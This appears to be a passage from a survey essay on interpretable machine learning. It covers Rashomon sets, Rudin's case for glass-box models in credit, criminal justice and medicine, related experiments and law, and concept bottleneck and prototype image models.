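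Whether the condition holds depends on the number of inputs. Semenova and colleagues list known approximation results, including one for functions that are constant on each of N regions, as a decision tree is on its leaves. When such a function approximates a smooth function of d inputs, the guaranteed error shrinks in proportion to N^(−1/d). Because of this curse of dimensionality, a tree that satisfies the condition may be far too large to read. "Simple" in the theorem also has only a technical meaning, such as belonging to a class with fewer models, so a person may not be able to understand a model that counts as simple.

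On many tabular datasets, a small model is nearly as accurate as a black box. Rudin, Zhong and colleagues (2024) return to the FICO loan data in *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models*. Random forests, boosted trees, neural networks and support vector machines (another common black box) correctly classified 69.7% to 72.7% of applicants. A decision tree with seven leaves, which a program found in 8.1 seconds, correctly classified about 72%. An additive model with 11 inputs and no interactions reached 72.3%.

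### What the experiments measured

Semenova and colleagues tested their argument on 38 public classification data sets, most of them with 15 to 25 inputs. On each, they trained logistic regression, CART, random forests, boosted trees and support vector machines. They could not measure the Rashomon ratio over all these model types at once, so they measured it over decision trees of depth 7, with a margin of 5 percentage points. For each split of the data, they drew 250,000 trees with random questions, gave each leaf the label that best fitted the training data, and corrected for this choice of labels.

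On those of the 38 data sets with the largest ratios, the five methods' training accuracies were within about 5 points of one another, and accuracy on new examples was similar to accuracy in training. Where the ratio was small, the methods sometimes performed alike and sometimes very differently. Similar scores from several methods therefore suggest that the Rashomon set is large but do not prove it.

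Even the "large" ratios were only about 10^−37% or 10^−38%, and the small ones were 10^−40% or less. This is partly because a full tree of depth 7 has 128 leaves, so there are 2^128 ways to label the leaves for any one choice of questions. If each choice of questions had exactly one good labelling, the ratio would be 3 × 10^−37%. The largest measured ratios are close to this, which suggests that on those data sets almost any choice of questions would give a good tree if the leaves had the right labels. Ratios this small also rule out the random-sample version of the argument, because the sample would have to contain more than 10^39 simple models for us to be confident that it included a good one.

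These results support the argument as it applies to tabular data, but a margin of 5 points is wide enough to cover most of the accuracy gaps between additive models and boosted trees. Semenova and colleagues also caution that trees of depth 7 may be a poor substitute for other models on data such as images.

### Why noisy outcomes enlarge the set

In a noiseless version of the lender's example, all 25 borrowers with both a late payment and a high balance default, and nobody else does. The best model then makes no errors and every other model makes at least 25, so the Rashomon set has one member and no simpler model is nearly as accurate. Reversing the outcomes of 40% of the borrowers in each group produces the original, noisy figures. The best model then makes more errors, and its lead over the next-best models shrinks from 25 errors to 5. In general, reversing a random share ρ of outcomes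 multiplies the expected difference between two models' error rates by 1 − 2ρ.

Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, describe a second effect, which works through the choices of the person training the model. Noise makes a model's measured error depend more on which examples happen to be in the sample. For a model with error rate e, the variance of the error on one example is e(1 − e). If a model is wrong 5% of the time and noise then reverses 20% of the outcomes, its error rate rises to 23% and the variance from 0.048 to 0.177. With high probability, the true error of any model in a set of M good ones exceeds its training error by at most

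(2 / 3n) log(M/η) + √( (2σ² / n) log(M/η) )

where n is the number of examples, σ² is the largest variance in the set, and η is the chance that the bound fails. If M/η is a million and there are 1,000 examples, the noise raises this limit from 4.5 to 7.9 percentage points.

Analysts usually switch to a simpler class of models when a model does worse on new examples than in training. When Semenova and colleagues added noise to real data, the tree depth that worked best for CART fell. On 19 data sets, they also found that simpler classes had higher Rashomon ratios, because each extra level of a tree adds bad trees faster than good ones. This is weaker evidence than a test that keeps the class fixed, since a ratio can rise simply because the class is smaller. In such a test on 12 data sets, they randomly reversed up to 25% of the outcomes, and the number of good trees of depth 4 rose on average.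 They say the link between noise and larger sets of good models rests mainly on experiments rather than on tight theoretical bounds.

Lending, criminal justice and medicine fit this account well. Whether a borrower repays depends partly on events after the loan, such as losing a job, so two people with identical records can have different outcomes. The same is true of re-arrest and of many illnesses. This may be why simple and complex methods did about equally well on the COMPAS records.

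However, noise gives an analyst much less reason to choose a simpler model class as data accumulate. With a million examples instead of 1,000, the same noise raises the limit only from 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points. This is consistent with the wider gap between additive models and boosted trees on large tables.

A Rashomon set can be large even without noise. Rudin and colleagues point out that the MNIST handwritten digits have clean labels but are so distinct that almost any method classifies them well. The set is smallest when a complicated function determines every label exactly. Imitating a trained black box is such a task, because the black box's outputs contain no noise. A simple model can therefore be as accurate as a black box on real outcomes and still imitate it poorly.

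### Image recognition and language

Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, limits the argument to noisy problems, such as predicting loan repayment, where a borrower's record does not settle the outcome. Anyone can check whether a photograph contains a chair, and so correct an annotator's mistake. Rudin treats both vision and language as noiseless problems, where neural networks dominate, and expects a weaker Rashomon effect in them, but does not measure the noise in either.

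In image recognition, the first premise seems to hold in some form. Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, trained batches of 100 copies of a small image network, ResNet-20, changing only random details such as the starting weights. On CIFAR-10 photographs, one batch averaged 86.7% accuracy with a standard deviation of 0.4 points, and many networks were nearly as good as the best.

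The second premise fails for raw pixels. All 100 networks had the same design and number of weights, so having many of them did not produce a simpler one. A readable model would need to nearly match their accuracy, but the linear classifier over CIFAR-10 pixels was right less than half as often. No known class of small models over pixels comes close to the accuracy of the good networks.

Nobody appears to have measured a Rashomon ratio over the whole class for large image networks or language models. Apicella and colleagues measured what share of their trained networks were nearly as good as the best, but training had already excluded almost all the bad weight settings. The 2019 experiments included a small task made from MNIST digits, but the models were decision trees. *Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks* (2025) introduces what it calls the first method for approximating the Rashomon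 set in computer vision, but only within one class of networks that compare parts of a picture with learned examples.

The ratio is also hard to define usefully for a large network. Reordering the units in a layer gives different weights but exactly the same function, so measuring the volume of weights counts each function many times. Counting distinct patterns of predictions avoids this. But once a class is flexible enough to produce every possible labelling of the training data, as a very large network can be, the share of good patterns depends only on the number of examples and the margin. For 100 examples with two possible labels and a margin of 5 points, the share is 6 × 10^−23, however hard the task is.

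Language does not fit neatly on the noiseless side. Some language tasks have a definite answer, but language models learn mainly by predicting missing or upcoming words, and "she opened the" could continue with "door", "letter" or "meeting". By Rudin's definition this is a noisy problem, yet larger models keep doing better at it. Researchers often describe the loss of a language model with N weights and D words or word pieces of training text as

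loss = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

where the other letters are positive constants that they fit to the results of training runs. E is the part that comes from the unpredictability of language, and no model can remove it. The second term is the cost of having a limited number of weights. It keeps shrinking as models grow, although each further reduction takes a larger increase in size. Madsen and colleagues fitted a formula of this kind to small models and predicted the loss of their 8-billion-parameter model to within 0.11 units.

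So noise alone is not enough to make a small model competitive. One likely reason is that Madsen and colleagues' model trained on more than a trillion word pieces, and with that much text, developers have little need to choose a simpler class of model to avoid overfitting. Language also has far more structure to learn than a loan table with 23 columns.

### Simplicity in a learned representation

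Defenders of the argument can reply that the simple model could take features as inputs instead of pixels or words. A network could turn a photograph into useful features, and a simple model could then use them to name the object. If every good classifier over those features has a simple classifier nearby, the theorem still applies.

In this form, the conclusion is easy to satisfy. ResNet-20 already ends in a linear classifier that uses 64 learned features to choose among the ten CIFAR-10 categories. This classifier is accurate and has 650 parameters, but nobody can interpret it without knowing what the features measure. The theorem takes the inputs as given, so it does not guarantee that they have meanings, that the features people can name are enough for an accurate model, or that anyone can follow how the network computes the features.

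A builder therefore has to show separately that the simple final step can use meaningful features without losing much accuracy. Showing this provides at most an interface guarantee. Madsen and colleagues offer some evidence that the loss can be small. In their tests, adding a layer of named concepts to a language model caused a small loss that did not grow with scale. This result comes from experiments on one design and does not follow from the existence theorem.

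### Equally accurate models with contradictory reasons

A large Rashomon set also has a drawback. In the lender's example, the rule based on late payments and the rule based on high balances each make 45 errors. A borrower who once paid late but has a low balance is refused under the first rule and approved under the second. A borrower with both problems is refused under both rules, but for different reasons.

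Rudin and colleagues found the same pattern in the FICO data. They scrambled one input at a time and measured how much each model's loss increased. A large increase means the model relies heavily on that input.

| Model | Accuracy | External risk estimate | Recent credit inquiries | Revolving credit in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees | 72.3% | 18% | 1% | 3% |
| Support vector machine | 72.7% | 15% | 1% | 12% |
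| Logistic regression | 73.1% | 2% | 2% | 23% |
| Two-layer additive model | 73.8% | 1% | 8% | 0% |

The models' accuracies are too close to justify choosing one over the other, but the models rely on different inputs. Scrambling the share of revolving credit in use hurts the logistic regression's performance more than any other change in the table, and has no effect on the additive model's. A lender could truthfully tell an applicant that this figure was decisive or that it was irrelevant, depending on which model the lender had picked.

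Making the model readable does not solve this problem. A glass-box model shows the reasons it uses, but it cannot show that these are the only reasonable ones. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) cites work by Black and colleagues, who call the result a "crisis of justifiability" because a rejected applicant can fairly object if an equally accurate model would have approved the loan.

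The noise that makes an accurate simple model more likely also allows more such conflicts. In their 2023 paper, Semenova and colleagues prove an upper limit on how often, on average, two distinct sets of predictions from the Rashomon set disagree. The limit is 2e(1 − e) + 2θ, where e is the best model's error rate plus the margin θ. With a margin of one percentage point, this is 8% of cases when the best model is wrong 2% of the time, but 43% when it is wrong 28% of the time, as on the FICO data. Actual disagreement can be much lower, and a larger set does not always have more of it. Apicella and colleagues found that varying the starting weights often produced fewer near-best networks than varying the order of the training data, but more disagreement among them.

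Rudin and colleagues see the variety mainly as an opportunity, because people can choose the model that best fits their knowledge or their standard of fairness. One program listed the 1,365 best sparse trees for the COMPAS data so that users could browse them. Heile, McTavish and colleagues report in *From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS* (2026) that listing even sparse trees can take immense amounts of memory and time, and they offer a much faster approximation that usually recovers almost the whole set. *Allocation Multiplicity* (2025) explains that researchers can list the set for sparse trees, additive models and scoring systems, but for neural networks they can only search it or sample from it. They may find an equally accurate network that would have approved a rejected applicant, but failing to find one does not show that none exists.

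## The argument for glass-box models in high-stakes decisions

If several equally accurate models would decide a loan or a parole hearing differently, there is a case for at least using one that the people affected can read. Rudin gives the best-known version of this case, which has four steps:

1. A post-hoc explanation cannot be completely faithful to a black box. If it were, it would compute the same thing, and people could discard the black box and keep the explanation.
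2. Mistakes in an opaque score, including typing errors in its inputs, are hard to notice and correct.
3. A glass-box model need not be less accurate, especially when the inputs have meanings of their own.
4. Therefore, for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should deploy a black box if a glass-box model performs equally well.

The conclusion is a conditional rule that would still let a hospital use a black box to read scans if no glass-box model performed as well. The rule would mainly shift work to companies, which would have to look for a glass-box model before selling a black box. Rudin also offers a weaker rule, under which a company could sell any black box but would have to report how accurate glass-box methods are on the same task.

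Rudin's own view is stricter than either rule. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019), which Rudin co-wrote, argues against using black boxes in high-stakes decisions unless they are "absolutely necessary", and expresses doubt that they ever are.

Two parts of the rule would be hard to enforce. A program can prove that a given class contains no better rule list, but nobody can search every kind of readable model. A company that made little effort could therefore truthfully report finding nothing. Regulators would also have to decide how close two models must be to count as performing equally well.

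### Can an explanation be faithful?

Rudin's point about faithfulness is correct, though limited. If an explanation agrees with a black box in 90% of cases, it is wrong about the other 10%, and users may not know which cases those are. Even an explanation that always agrees with the black box can be unfaithful, because it can reach the same answers from different facts. Rudin thinks this may be why ProPublica's linear model linked COMPAS scores to race.

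An explanation can also be accurate but leave out too much. Rudin shows two heat maps of the parts of a dog photograph that an image classifier used. The map for "Siberian husky" is almost the same as the map for "transverse flute", so the maps don't explain why the classifier chose one label over the other.

*A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2021) gives an example from consumer credit. A customer receives one notice from a rating agency praising them for using less than 30% of their available credit, and another warning that having fewer than five open accounts can look risky. The customer cannot tell whether opening another account would help, because neither notice shows how the score combines the two facts.

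However, this argument only rules out a complete explanation. A partial statement about a black box can be exactly true. If a lender tells an applicant that the model would have approved the loan with $5,000 less debt, anyone with access to the model can check this by running it again with the lower debt. Rudin objects that these counterfactual explanations may not be useful, because many different changes could reverse a decision and the lender does not know which would be easiest for the applicant.

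*In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* argues that even approximate explanations can give clinicians a better working understanding of a black box, make clinicians who use it more accurate, and help them justify their decisions. Experiments are needed to find out whether glass-box models help people more than these explanations do.

### Do readers catch the mistakes?

Not all of Rudin's examples of unnoticed mistakes involve complexity. In one, a parole board turned down Glenn Rodriguez because of what Rudin describes as a miscalculated COMPAS score. COMPAS is probably simple enough to read, so publishing its formula would have let Rodriguez check the calculation. In another, during the 2018 California wildfires, Google displayed ratings from the company BreezoMeter that described the air as good while people were finding ash on their cars. BreezoMeter's model is secret, so outsiders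 cannot tell whether a readable one would have made the same mistake.

A third example does involve a complex model, a neural network for chest X-rays. It had learned to use the word "portable", which appeared on images from mobile machines and had nothing to do with the patient's lungs. Rudin accepts that a post-hoc explanation would also have exposed this mistake.

Readable models have a clearer advantage when a model leaves out a relevant fact. COMPAS does not consider how serious the current crime is, so judges have to account for that themselves, and Rudin suspects that many do not know it is left out. Anyone who could see the formula would notice the omission.

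These examples assume that people who can see how a model works will use what they see. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested this in four experiments with 3,800 people in total. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear model. The model had either two inputs (bathrooms and floor area) or eight, and its weights were either shown or hidden. All versions gave the same predictions for the apartments in the main comparison, so any differences in behaviour came from how the researchers presented the model.

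In the first experiment, 1,250 people were each assigned one of these four versions or no model. After practising on ten apartments, those with a model guessed what it would predict for each of twelve more, saw its prediction, and then gave their own estimate of the price. People who saw the two-input model with its weights guessed its predictions most accurately. But they followed their model's predictions no more closely than people who saw the eight-input black box, even though following the model would have improved their estimates for ordinary apartments.

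The last apartment tested whether people could catch a mistake by the model. It had one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet of floor space. The two-input model added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot, so the bathrooms contributed $1,050,000 and the floor space $726,000. People who could see these weights gave estimates closer to the inflated prediction than people using a black box did, even though the weights might have helped them notice the problem.

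The other three experiments help to explain this result:

- With 750 new participants and prices scaled down to typical American levels, the results were much the same.
- With 1,000 participants who estimated every price before seeing the model, seeing the weights no longer made people worse at correcting its mistakes, but it did not make them better.
- With 800 participants, half of whom saw a warning that certain apartments were unusual, seeing the weights made people worse at correcting mistakes only if they had no warning.

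Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that the numbers overloaded people and distracted them from the apartment they were pricing. In the first two experiments, people who saw the eight-input model with visible weights did worst at predicting the model's output, following it and estimating prices. Glass-box models with many inputs may therefore be especially hard to use well.

The participants were members of the public doing a short online task, so doctors or loan officers who use the same score every day might do better. The study also contains evidence for glass-box models. The researchers designed the three-bathroom apartment by reading the weights and noticing how much the model would overvalue extra bathrooms, which they say would have been harder with a black box. Someone inspecting a model before anyone uses it can look for this kind of flaw, but everyday users have to judge one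 case after another. Rudin's claim about mistakes is therefore better supported for inspectors than for everyday users.

Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues, in *It's Just Not That Simple* (2022), question whether glass-box models are easier to understand. They studied two public-policy tasks and measured understanding partly by whether people could anticipate a model's output or identify its most important input. They found that black boxes could be as explainable to users as supposedly interpretable models. They suggest one reason is that more information about a model can confuse people, which fits the apartment results.

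### Does accuracy suffer?

Rudin and Radin (2019), in *Why Are We Using Black Box Models in AI*, describe a debate in which the audience had to choose between a human surgeon who could explain everything but had a 15% risk of killing the patient, and a robot that answered no questions but had a 2% risk of failure. All but one person chose the robot. Rudin and Radin object that nobody had explained why the more accurate surgeon had to be the opaque one.

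In the 2018 paper, Rudin reports never having encountered a high-stakes application that needed a fully black-box model. Rudin lists applications in healthcare, criminal justice, energy reliability and financial risk. In one, Rudin helped predict failures in New York City's electrical grid using data that included repair tickets and cable records dating back to the 1890s. On the same version of the data, the performance of different algorithms varied by at most 1%. The team made larger gains by interpreting the results, correcting the data and trying again. Its most accurate models were sparse and used meaningful inputs.

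These tasks suit glass-box models because their inputs are meaningful and their outcomes are noisy. Rudin's experience is good evidence about such tasks but little evidence about tasks that start from raw images or open-ended text.

Wider surveys are less favourable to glass-box models. *AI Can Be Both Accurate and Transparent* (2023) reports that in a test on nearly 100 data sets, a more explainable model could replace a black box without losing accuracy about 70% of the time. The conditional rule would have allowed the black box in the other 30%. *Interpretable machine learning for genomics* says that glass-box models cannot adequately represent many interesting real-world problems. Since Rudin wrote, the newest tabular foundation models have also come to outperform additive models by a wide margin on public benchmarks, so the rule could now allow companies to use black boxes more often,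 unless regulators ignore small differences in accuracy.

### The FICO credit challenge

The clearest public test of the accuracy claim came in 2018, when FICO invited researchers to predict defaults on home-equity credit lines and explain their predictions. Rudin says the organisers told entrants to build a black box and explain it afterwards. A team that included Rudin submitted a glass-box model instead. The team's paper, *An Interpretable Model with Globally Consistent Explanations for Credit Risk* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2018), describes the instructions more mildly, as asking for explanations but not necessarily for a model that people could read as a whole.

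The team's two-layer additive model sorts the 23 inputs into ten groups with names such as "delinquency". For each group, a small scoring model produces a probability of default. The final model takes a weighted sum of these probabilities, adds a constant, and converts the result into an overall probability.

For example, an applicant whose external risk estimate is below 64 gets 1.799 points, one with an estimate between 64 and 70 gets 1.017, and the points keep falling, to −1.094 for an estimate of 81 or more. The training procedure guarantees that a higher estimate never increases the predicted risk, and it applies the same kind of constraint to every other input that FICO said should move risk in one direction. Without this constraint, a model might penalise some applicants for having a longer credit history.

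In the 2021 paper, Chen and colleagues compared this model with many others by splitting the data into ten parts and testing on each in turn. They trained most of the other models twice, first on the original inputs and then on the yes-or-no conditions they had prepared for their own model, such as "external risk estimate below 64". These are some of the average accuracies:

| Model | Original inputs | Prepared conditions |
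|---|---|---|
| Two-layer additive model | – | 73.8% |
| One-layer additive model | – | 73.6% |
| XGBoost (boosted trees) | 70.9% | 73.2% |
| Logistic regression | 69.9% | 73.1% |
| Neural network, two layers | 68.4% | 73.1% |
| Neural network, eight layers | 67.4% | 72.2% |
| Random forest | 67.9% | 69.7% |

Preparing the inputs improved the models in this table by 1.8 to 4.8 percentage points. After this preparation, most of the models were within about one point of the best, less than the typical two-point variation between test sets. The comparison gives no sign that the additive model lost accuracy by being readable, and Rudin's claim does not require it to beat the black boxes.

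The test's results may not apply to ordinary borrowers, because about half the customers in the data defaulted. The test is also limited because FICO supplied inputs that already had meanings. One of these inputs, the external risk estimate, summarizes other risk markers. The glass-box model shows how many points this estimate contributes, but not how it was calculated.

Rudin's team received a special recognition award, and a team from IBM won the top prize. According to FICO, the judges measured how useful the explanations were to a data scientist who could not see the model's prediction, and how long they took to read. IBM's entry was also a glass-box model, made of a few rules. FICO still concluded that the winners had shown that "complex machine learning algorithms can also be explainable".

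### Is validated accuracy enough?

The philosopher Alex John London argues that in medicine, testing that something works matters more than explaining how. *Black-box assisted medical decisions* recounts that doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without understanding its mechanism, and that researchers still cannot explain why lithium stabilises mood. On this view, doctors who accept these drugs on evidence that they work should not reject a well-tested model just because it is opaque.

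Suppose 10,000 patients have a disease, and a black box detects 95% of them while the best glass-box model detects 93%. Using the glass-box model would miss 200 more patients. That is a strong objection to banning black boxes, but not to Rudin's rule, which requires a glass-box model only when it performs as well as the black box.

London and Rudin disagree more directly about what reading a model adds to testing it. In the pneumonia study, researchers could see from a readable model that asthma lowered the predicted risk of death. London replies that this prediction was correct for patients who receive the usual care, and that the mistake would have been to use it for another purpose without testing it for that use. But a direct test would have meant sending asthmatic patients home to see what happened, while reading the model let researchers find the danger without putting anyone at risk.

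Some critics of London also argue that patients are owed more than accuracy. *"Just" Accuracy?* argues that fair procedure requires an explanation for decisions about scarce medical resources. A patient refused an intensive care bed cannot contest the decision if the only reason given is that the model is usually right.

Recent work mostly looks for conditions under which opaque models are acceptable. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, a 2025 review, finds a compelling case against autonomous black boxes in medicine, but not against every medical system that lacks an explanation. *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?*, also from 2025, suggests that doctors and patients need explanations most while a system is new.

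Astronomers have begun to consider machine learning for turning telescope data into images of black holes. In *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging*, Doboszewski and Elder (2026) argue that astronomers can trust an opaque method where other methods independently check its results, and that they then have little need to make it interpretable. Such checks are harder to get in criminal justice. If a judge keeps someone in jail because of a risk score, nobody finds out whether that person would have reoffended after release.

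### Labour and trade secrets

Rudin concedes that good glass-box models take more work. Experts have to decide what would make a model readable in their field and prepare suitable inputs, and a program then has to solve a harder optimisation problem. One of Rudin's collaborators spent months adding, removing and rounding variables by hand to make a scoring system, before an algorithm helped finish the task. Rudin replies that in high-stakes decisions, analysts' time costs less than a flawed model. This may be true for society as a whole, but the company that pays the analysts often doesn't suffer from the mistake.

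Better software has since reduced some of this work. In 2021, *A United States Fair Lending Perspective on Machine Learning* listed several kinds of accurate, interpretable models for lenders, including EBMs and optimal sparse trees. Many organisations still lack staff who know how to build them.

Trade secrecy is a harder obstacle, because a company cannot easily charge for each use of a three-line rule that anyone can copy. Companies that want to keep their models secret also have a reason to avoid simple ones, since outsiders could work out a very sparse formula from its answers. In their 2018 paper, Chen and colleagues admit that they may have served FICO's customers better than FICO, and that businesses don't usually want a fully readable model. Rudin sees policy as the only solution, and suggests paying developers a lump sum to build models and release them to the public.

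Companies also argue that secrecy stops people from gaming a score. Rudin answers that a well-designed score should reward real improvement, so that anyone who raises their credit score also becomes a safer borrower. This works for inputs such as paying on time, but less well for fraud detection, where criminals would learn from a published rule which payments to avoid.

### What the law requires

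The Equal Credit Opportunity Act has required US lenders to explain credit refusals since the 1970s. According to *Towards algorithm auditing*, lenders comply by listing reasons, generally no more than four. The Act's implementing regulation requires these to be the specific, principal reasons for the refusal, and its official commentary adds that they must accurately describe factors the lender actually considered or scored. The lender does not have to say how or why each factor counted against the applicant. A black box is therefore legal if the lender can reliably identify the main factors, although they are easier to identify with a glass-box model.

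European data-protection law gives people a right to meaningful information about the logic of certain automated decisions. Rudin complained in 2018 that it was unclear whether such explanations had to be accurate or faithful. The EU's Court of Justice partly settled this in February 2025, in the case of a customer who was refused a €10-a-month mobile phone contract because of an automated credit check. The court held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied. It said that providing a complex formula would not be enough, but that explaining how far different personal data would have changed the result could be. This is close to the counterfactual explanation that Rudin considers insufficient. The court also held that a company cannot simply refuse by citing trade secrecy, and must let a court or regulator weigh the competing interests.

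The EU AI Act of 2024 treats most systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk. Providers must make these systems transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret the output, and must design them so that people can oversee them. Anyone seriously affected by a decision based on such a system's output can ask the organisation for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. These duties take effect in stages, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying many of the rules for high-risk systems.

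These laws require lenders and other organisations to provide information about a decision, but none requires them to use a glass-box model, even when an equally accurate one exists.

### Decisions aided by a language model

The hardest case for Rudin's rule is a high-stakes decision made with a general-purpose language model. Suppose a doctor gives one 20 pages of free-text notes on a patient and asks which diagnoses to consider. No glass-box model can answer equally well from notes that could concern any illness. The rule requires a glass-box model only when one performs equally well, so the doctor may use the language model.

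The rule only compares one model with another, so it can permit a model that is not good enough for the decision. The doctor still needs evidence that the language model is accurate for this kind of patient and question. That evidence is harder to collect for a general-purpose system than for a score with one use, because good results on one kind of question do not guarantee good results on another.

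The language model can also write out reasons for its answer, but these may not describe the computation that produced it. Rudin's warning about post-hoc explanations applies especially to these reasons, because fluent reasons can be persuasive even when they are unfaithful. The doctor can still check each reason against the notes and medical knowledge, which tests whether the advice is sound but doesn't show how the model arrived at it. In lending, unfaithful reasons would also create a legal problem, because American lenders must report the factors they actually used.

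The rule has more effect if we apply it to each part of a decision. A lender might use a language model to count the late payments in a long file, have an employee check the count, and then enter it into a short scoring system. It is hard to avoid using a black box to read the file, but a glass-box model may calculate the risk just as accurately, in which case the rule would require one. Under Rudin's weaker rule, a company that wanted a language model to make the whole decision would have to report how well the language model, employee check and scoring system performed together.

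Some decisions are harder to divide this way. In the doctor's case, much of the difficulty is deciding which facts in the notes matter, and no short list of inputs could cover every illness. For such tasks, the conditional rule will restrict the choice of model only if someone builds a readable language model that is equally capable.

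## Image models that reason through concepts or prototypes

Individual pixel values mean too little for a short rule to use directly, so researchers have built image models that work in two stages. An opaque network turns the pixels into a few readable quantities, such as whether a bird's beak is curved, and a simple model decides from those. A lender can do the same with a long file, using one system to extract facts and a short scoring system to calculate the risk.

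### Concept bottleneck models

*Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) writes this design as x → c → y, where x is the image, c is a list of concepts that people named in advance, and y is the prediction. A network g estimates the concepts from the image, and a second model f computes the prediction, f(g(x)), from those estimates alone. Builders can convert an ordinary network by giving one of its layers exactly one unit per concept and penalising those units during training when they disagree with human labels. The trained model takes only the image as input.

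Suppose a model has to tell a northern cardinal from a scarlet tanager, two red American birds, using five concepts. The last step multiplies each concept's value by a weight and adds up the results for each species. These are the values for one photograph of a cardinal:

| Concept | Value | Weight for cardinal | Weight for tanager |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red body | 0.9 | 1 | 1 |
| Crest on the head | 0.1 | 3 | −3 |
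| Black face | 0.2 | 2 | −2 |
| Cone-shaped beak | 0.6 | 2 | −1 |
| Black wings | 0.6 | −3 | 4 |

The cardinal's total is 0.9 + 0.3 + 0.4 + 1.2 − 1.8 = 1.0 and the tanager's is 2.0, so the model gives the wrong answer. Someone who knows neither species can still compare the values with the photograph, and may notice that the wings are red and only look dark because they are in shadow. They can then change "black wings" from 0.6 to 0, which raises the cardinal's total to 2.8, lowers the tanager's to −0.4 and corrects the prediction.

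Koh and colleagues compare three ways of training such a model. Independent training trains f on the true concept labels and g on the images, and connects them only afterwards. Sequential training trains g first, then trains f on g's estimates, including their errors. Joint training trains both at once by minimising the error on the final label plus λ times the error on the concepts, so with a small λ the concept estimates can become less accurate if that improves the final predictions.

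They tested all three on two tasks. The first uses CUB, a set of 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, with 112 yes-or-no concepts. In the second, the model grades arthritis in 36,369 knee X-rays from 0 to 3, using ten concepts such as bone spurs and a narrow joint space. The knee results are root mean square errors, which measure the typical error in grades.

| Model | Bird species wrong | Error in knee grade |
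|---|---|---|
| Independent | 24.0% | 0.435 |
| Sequential | 24.3% | 0.418 |
| Joint | 19.9% | 0.418 |
| Unrestricted network | 17.5% | 0.441 |

The bottleneck did not reduce accuracy on the X-rays, and the sequential model needed only about a quarter of the training data to match the unrestricted network. This task suits the design unusually well because radiologists assign the grade by assessing the same ten concepts. On the birds, the joint model recovered most of the accuracy lost to the bottleneck, but only by adjusting what the concepts meant.

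Correcting concepts also worked well on the X-rays. Replacing two of the ten concept estimates with the true values reduced the error from over 0.4 to about 0.3. Independent training gave the best results once all the concepts were correct, because f had trained on true concept values. When joint training put too little weight on the concepts, correcting them made the predictions slightly worse. A program supplied all the corrections, so the experiment does not show how well radiologists would choose them.

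The knee model's last step was itself a small three-layer neural network. Koh and colleagues also tried a weighted sum, which is easier to read. It was about as accurate before any corrections, but corrections improved it less, and the researchers could not explain why.

### Prototypes and pixel contributions

Some image models use examples instead of named concepts. ProtoPNet, which Chen, Rudin and colleagues introduced in 2019, divides a photograph into a grid of patches and describes each patch with a list of numbers. It compares these lists with those of about ten stored patches for each bird species, all from real training photographs. It scores each stored patch by its similarity to the closest match in the new photograph, then predicts the species from a weighted sum of the scores. If a patch has a similarity of 3.0 to a stored patch of a cardinal's crest and the weight is 1.2, it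 adds 3.6 points to the cardinal's total. A reader can view side by side the two patches that the model treats as similar.

Single ProtoPNets correctly classified 76% to 80% of CUB photographs cropped to the bird. They were at most 3.5 percentage points less accurate than ordinary networks of the same design, and a few were more accurate.

Readers can see which two patches the model compares, but not whether they match because of colour, texture or lighting. The evidence may also lie outside the highlighted patch. Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) point out in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* that in common image networks, each position in the grid receives information from most or all of the photograph.

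B-cos networks, which Böhle and colleagues introduced in 2022, show how much each pixel contributes. In the formula that Gao and colleagues give, a unit whose weights have a total length of 1 outputs

‖x‖ × |cos θ|^B × sign(cos θ)

where ‖x‖ is the length of the unit's input vector and θ is the angle between the inputs and the weights. With B = 1, this is an ordinary weighted sum. With B = 2, it is the weighted sum multiplied by |cos θ|, so a unit keeps 90% of its output if cos θ is 0.9 but only 10% if it is 0.1. Training therefore favours weights that line up closely with useful patterns.

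For any one image, these multipliers are fixed numbers. If the network has no other non-linear steps, its layers together reduce to a single weighted sum over the pixels. A reader can plot how much each pixel contributes to the score for "cardinal", and the contributions add up to exactly that score. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, a B-cos version of the standard network ResNet-50 has reached about 76% accuracy, nearly the same as the original.

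This avoids the approximation in many post-hoc heat maps, but the weighted sum is different for every image, so the reader learns which pixels counted in one photograph but not a rule that would apply to the next. Neither prototypes nor pixel contributions have names, such as "black wings", that a user could check and correct.

### When a concept carries more than its name

Named concepts have their own problem, called leakage, in which a concept's value carries information that its name does not describe. The values are usually scores between 0 and 1, and the last step can use small differences between them. Suppose two species both have red wings, but joint training leads the network to score "red wings" at 0.9 for one and 0.7 for the other. A reader would take 0.7 as slight doubt about the colour, but the last step can calculate 10 × (score − 0.8), which is +1 for the first species and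 −1 for the second, and so distinguish them every time.

*Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) defines the amount of leakage as

I(y; ĉ | c) = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c)

where H measures uncertainty, y is the label, c contains the yes-or-no concepts and ĉ contains the scores. If the two species are equally common, knowing that the wings are red leaves one bit of uncertainty about the species. Knowing the score as well leaves none, so the concept leaks one bit.

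*Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) demonstrated the effect with artificial data in which the concepts had no bearing on the label. A model that used the concept scores still classified the data accurately, but rounding each score to yes or no reduced accuracy to about 50%, the level expected from irrelevant concepts. Leaked information can also be unrelated to the concept's name. In an example from *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025), a model improves its predictions of who is male by encoding the name of a basketball team in the concept "young".

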